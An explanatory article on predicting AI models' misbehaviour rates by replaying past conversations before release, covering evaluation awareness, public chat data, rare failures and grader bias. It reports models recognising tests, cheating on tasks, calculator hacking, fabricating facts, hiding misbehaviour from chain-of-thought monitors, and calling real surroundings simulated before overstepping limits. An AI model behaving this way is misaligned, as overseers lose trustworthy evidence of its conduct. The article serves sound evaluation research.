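But OpenAI didn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in later cards. An insurer that expects to improve its replay software should keep the old version so that it can still make a fair comparison after the release.

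A faithful replay is harder when the model uses tools. If the new model sends the claims database the same query as the old one, the insurer can return the stored result. If it sends a different query, the log contains no result to return, and the live database may have changed since March. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

For programming tasks, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. In a test on about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with its coding agent, a judge had to pick the real continuation from a real and a simulated one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information. The error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood that day, past tool results and read-only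 access to network services. In the two latest cards, which used a newer judge, the figure was about 42%.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Even with the right cases, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Williams and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked it directly whether the transcript was from a test. They also measured how often the tested model's chain of thought contained reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would grade or monitor the model.

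| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests of covert scheming | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.9% | 0.8% |

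The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations look real because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation.

The two columns measure different things. The detector recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about oversight while solving one. One part of the scheming suite, a set of questions about literature, had a detection rate of 99.7% and no reasoning about oversight. So a test can be recognisable without prompting the model to think about being tested, at least in its chain of thought.

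Reasoning about oversight also doesn't always change what the model does. The researchers had an AI monitor rate, from 0 to 100, how far such reasoning influenced the model's decisions. The average was 73 in the tests of cheating and 0.08 in real conversations. The monitor based its ratings on the model's chain of thought and actions, which can't establish what the model would have done without that reasoning.

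None of this shows whether models hallucinate more or less when tested, because the comparison didn't include a standard hallucination benchmark. A SimpleQA question looks like a quiz question, so a model could probably recognise it as a test. It might then be more careful, or it might guess more readily if its training rewarded guesses on similar questions. The insurer could find out by giving the assistant the same 200 claims twice, once as bare exam problems and once as ordinary files with a customer's messages and phone number. If the hallucination rates differ, the format affects behaviour, even if the assistant doesn't mention a test in its reasoning.

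Replays may also become easier for models to recognise. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models produced the original sessions, so the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may exist because Astra shows such awareness more often in any setting, rather than because the replay was unrealistic. A fair comparison would need Astra's rate in real work. On tasks where neither model's chain of thought showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This suggests that awareness expressed in the chain of thought didn't cause most of the improvement.

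Unexpected events can make a model suspicious in real use too. According to a reply under the forum post announcing the study by Williams and colleagues, triggers include tool errors and files that changed since the model last looked at them. The commenter suggests this is why the ChatGPT replay showed slightly less awareness than real use. If so, removing every glitch from a replay could make it less realistic.

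Outside testers have been more cautious about Astra. The safety lab Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't yet tell how much this affected its actions. The institute also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before overstepping their limits.

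### Public conversations in place of private logs

ChatGPT's logs are private, but outside researchers can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users let their anonymised chats be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but it would still lead a buyer to choose wrongly in more than a third of comparisons.

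In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that, for a slightly larger set of models, about 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not a rate of 0.3% from one of 1%. In the replay, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the models that wrote the original replies were released years before the behaviour first appeared.

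WildChat did much worse on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most connected to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. These include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, so the public data are weakest on the categories closest to hallucination. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

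The size of the difference is less clear. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the six categories were about 37 times as large as those in the others, but they also report an average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories. An error factor can't be less than 1, so if the six averaged 37 or more, the average for all eight would be at least 28. Perhaps the 37 refers to differences in rates instead of ratios. Their other measure, which allows for chance in rare events, also shows significantly larger errors in the six categories.

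Another obstacle for outsiders is that companies generally don't let them read the raw chain of thought. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error in misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader has little other evidence of doubt when the reply sounds confident.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for any misalignment in the replies. For the 11 models they could compare, their ranking was nearly identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes test conversations. They concede that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary failings, including hallucination. They couldn't check whether the scores matched rates in actual use because they didn't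 have the other companies' logs.

### When the cases change

A replay forecasts errors on old cases, which may differ from those that come up once the new model is in use. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January, while the outcomes date from 12 to 26 March. Users may have found new uses for ChatGPT in between, and a more capable model may attract harder questions.

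Williams and colleagues found that rates could vary a lot from week to week under a single model. This variation was larger than the change from one model to the next in the typical category, but smaller in the categories that changed most. Some of it may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions, rather than from users. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of conversations from a long period.

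The insurer can adjust its forecast for a change it expects. Suppose water claims make up 20% of March's cases, and hallucinations appear in 4% of the replayed letters about water claims and 0.5% of the rest. The forecast is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%. If the insurer expects floods to raise the share of water claims to half, the forecast becomes 2.25%. This works only if the flood claims resemble March's water claims. The method can't account for a new kind of policy, or a new tool that lets the assistant pay claims directly, because no old record contains one.

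Williams and colleagues found that, with a perfect test environment, changes in the conversations would have put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. This result covers only successive versions of one product over a few months, and they warn against taking it as evidence that the method would cope with a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

### Failures too rare to appear

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also searched about 700,000 of its real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. From this they derived a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000.

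The researchers assumed that the search would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. A kind of failure with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, so the chance of missing any at least this common is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

The assumption about the search is the weak point. The evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that failure was fairly common. A subtle kind of false statement could appear 50 times without the search detecting it as a pattern. Even a failure just below the threshold would occur more than 2,800 times a day on a service that sends 100 million replies daily.

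Sheahan and Carroll also mention a different kind of limit for WildChat, 0.003%, which is the rate at which a failure has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. One example may be enough to investigate a failure, but not to estimate its rate. For known kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages.

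Some failures are far rarer than any of these limits. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and then weighting the results, as the insurer did with complaints. But this requires knowing which conversations those are, and old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a failure peculiar to the new model. Deliberately hard tests remain the better way to look for such failures, even though their scores can't be converted into rates.

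### The developer's logs and the developer's grader

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts using the same graders before and after the release. This makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors that the graders make both times. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 150 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags another 150. If the replay is accurate, the forecast and the later measurement will match at 300 per 100,000, even though the true rate is half that.

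This problem probably affects fabricated facts, because OpenAI itself suspects false alarms in that category. The grader also depends on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. A lower measured rate of fabricated facts could therefore mean that a model fabricates less, or only that its fabrication is less often visible in its reasoning.

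Everyone who wrote the study works at OpenAI, and nobody outside the company appears to have replicated it. Another developer could repeat the work on its own logs, but an outside auditor would need a developer's cooperation. Ideally, the auditor would receive a random sample of the original conversations, the model's reasoning and the grader's instructions, so that people could grade some of the replies independently.

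The insurer has an easier task because it owns its decision records and can replay March's claims with the new model before buying it. Its auditors can compare each draft with the customer's policy, which will reveal an invented exclusion whatever the chain of thought contains. After a month of use, they can draw a new random sample of letters and see how far off the forecast was.
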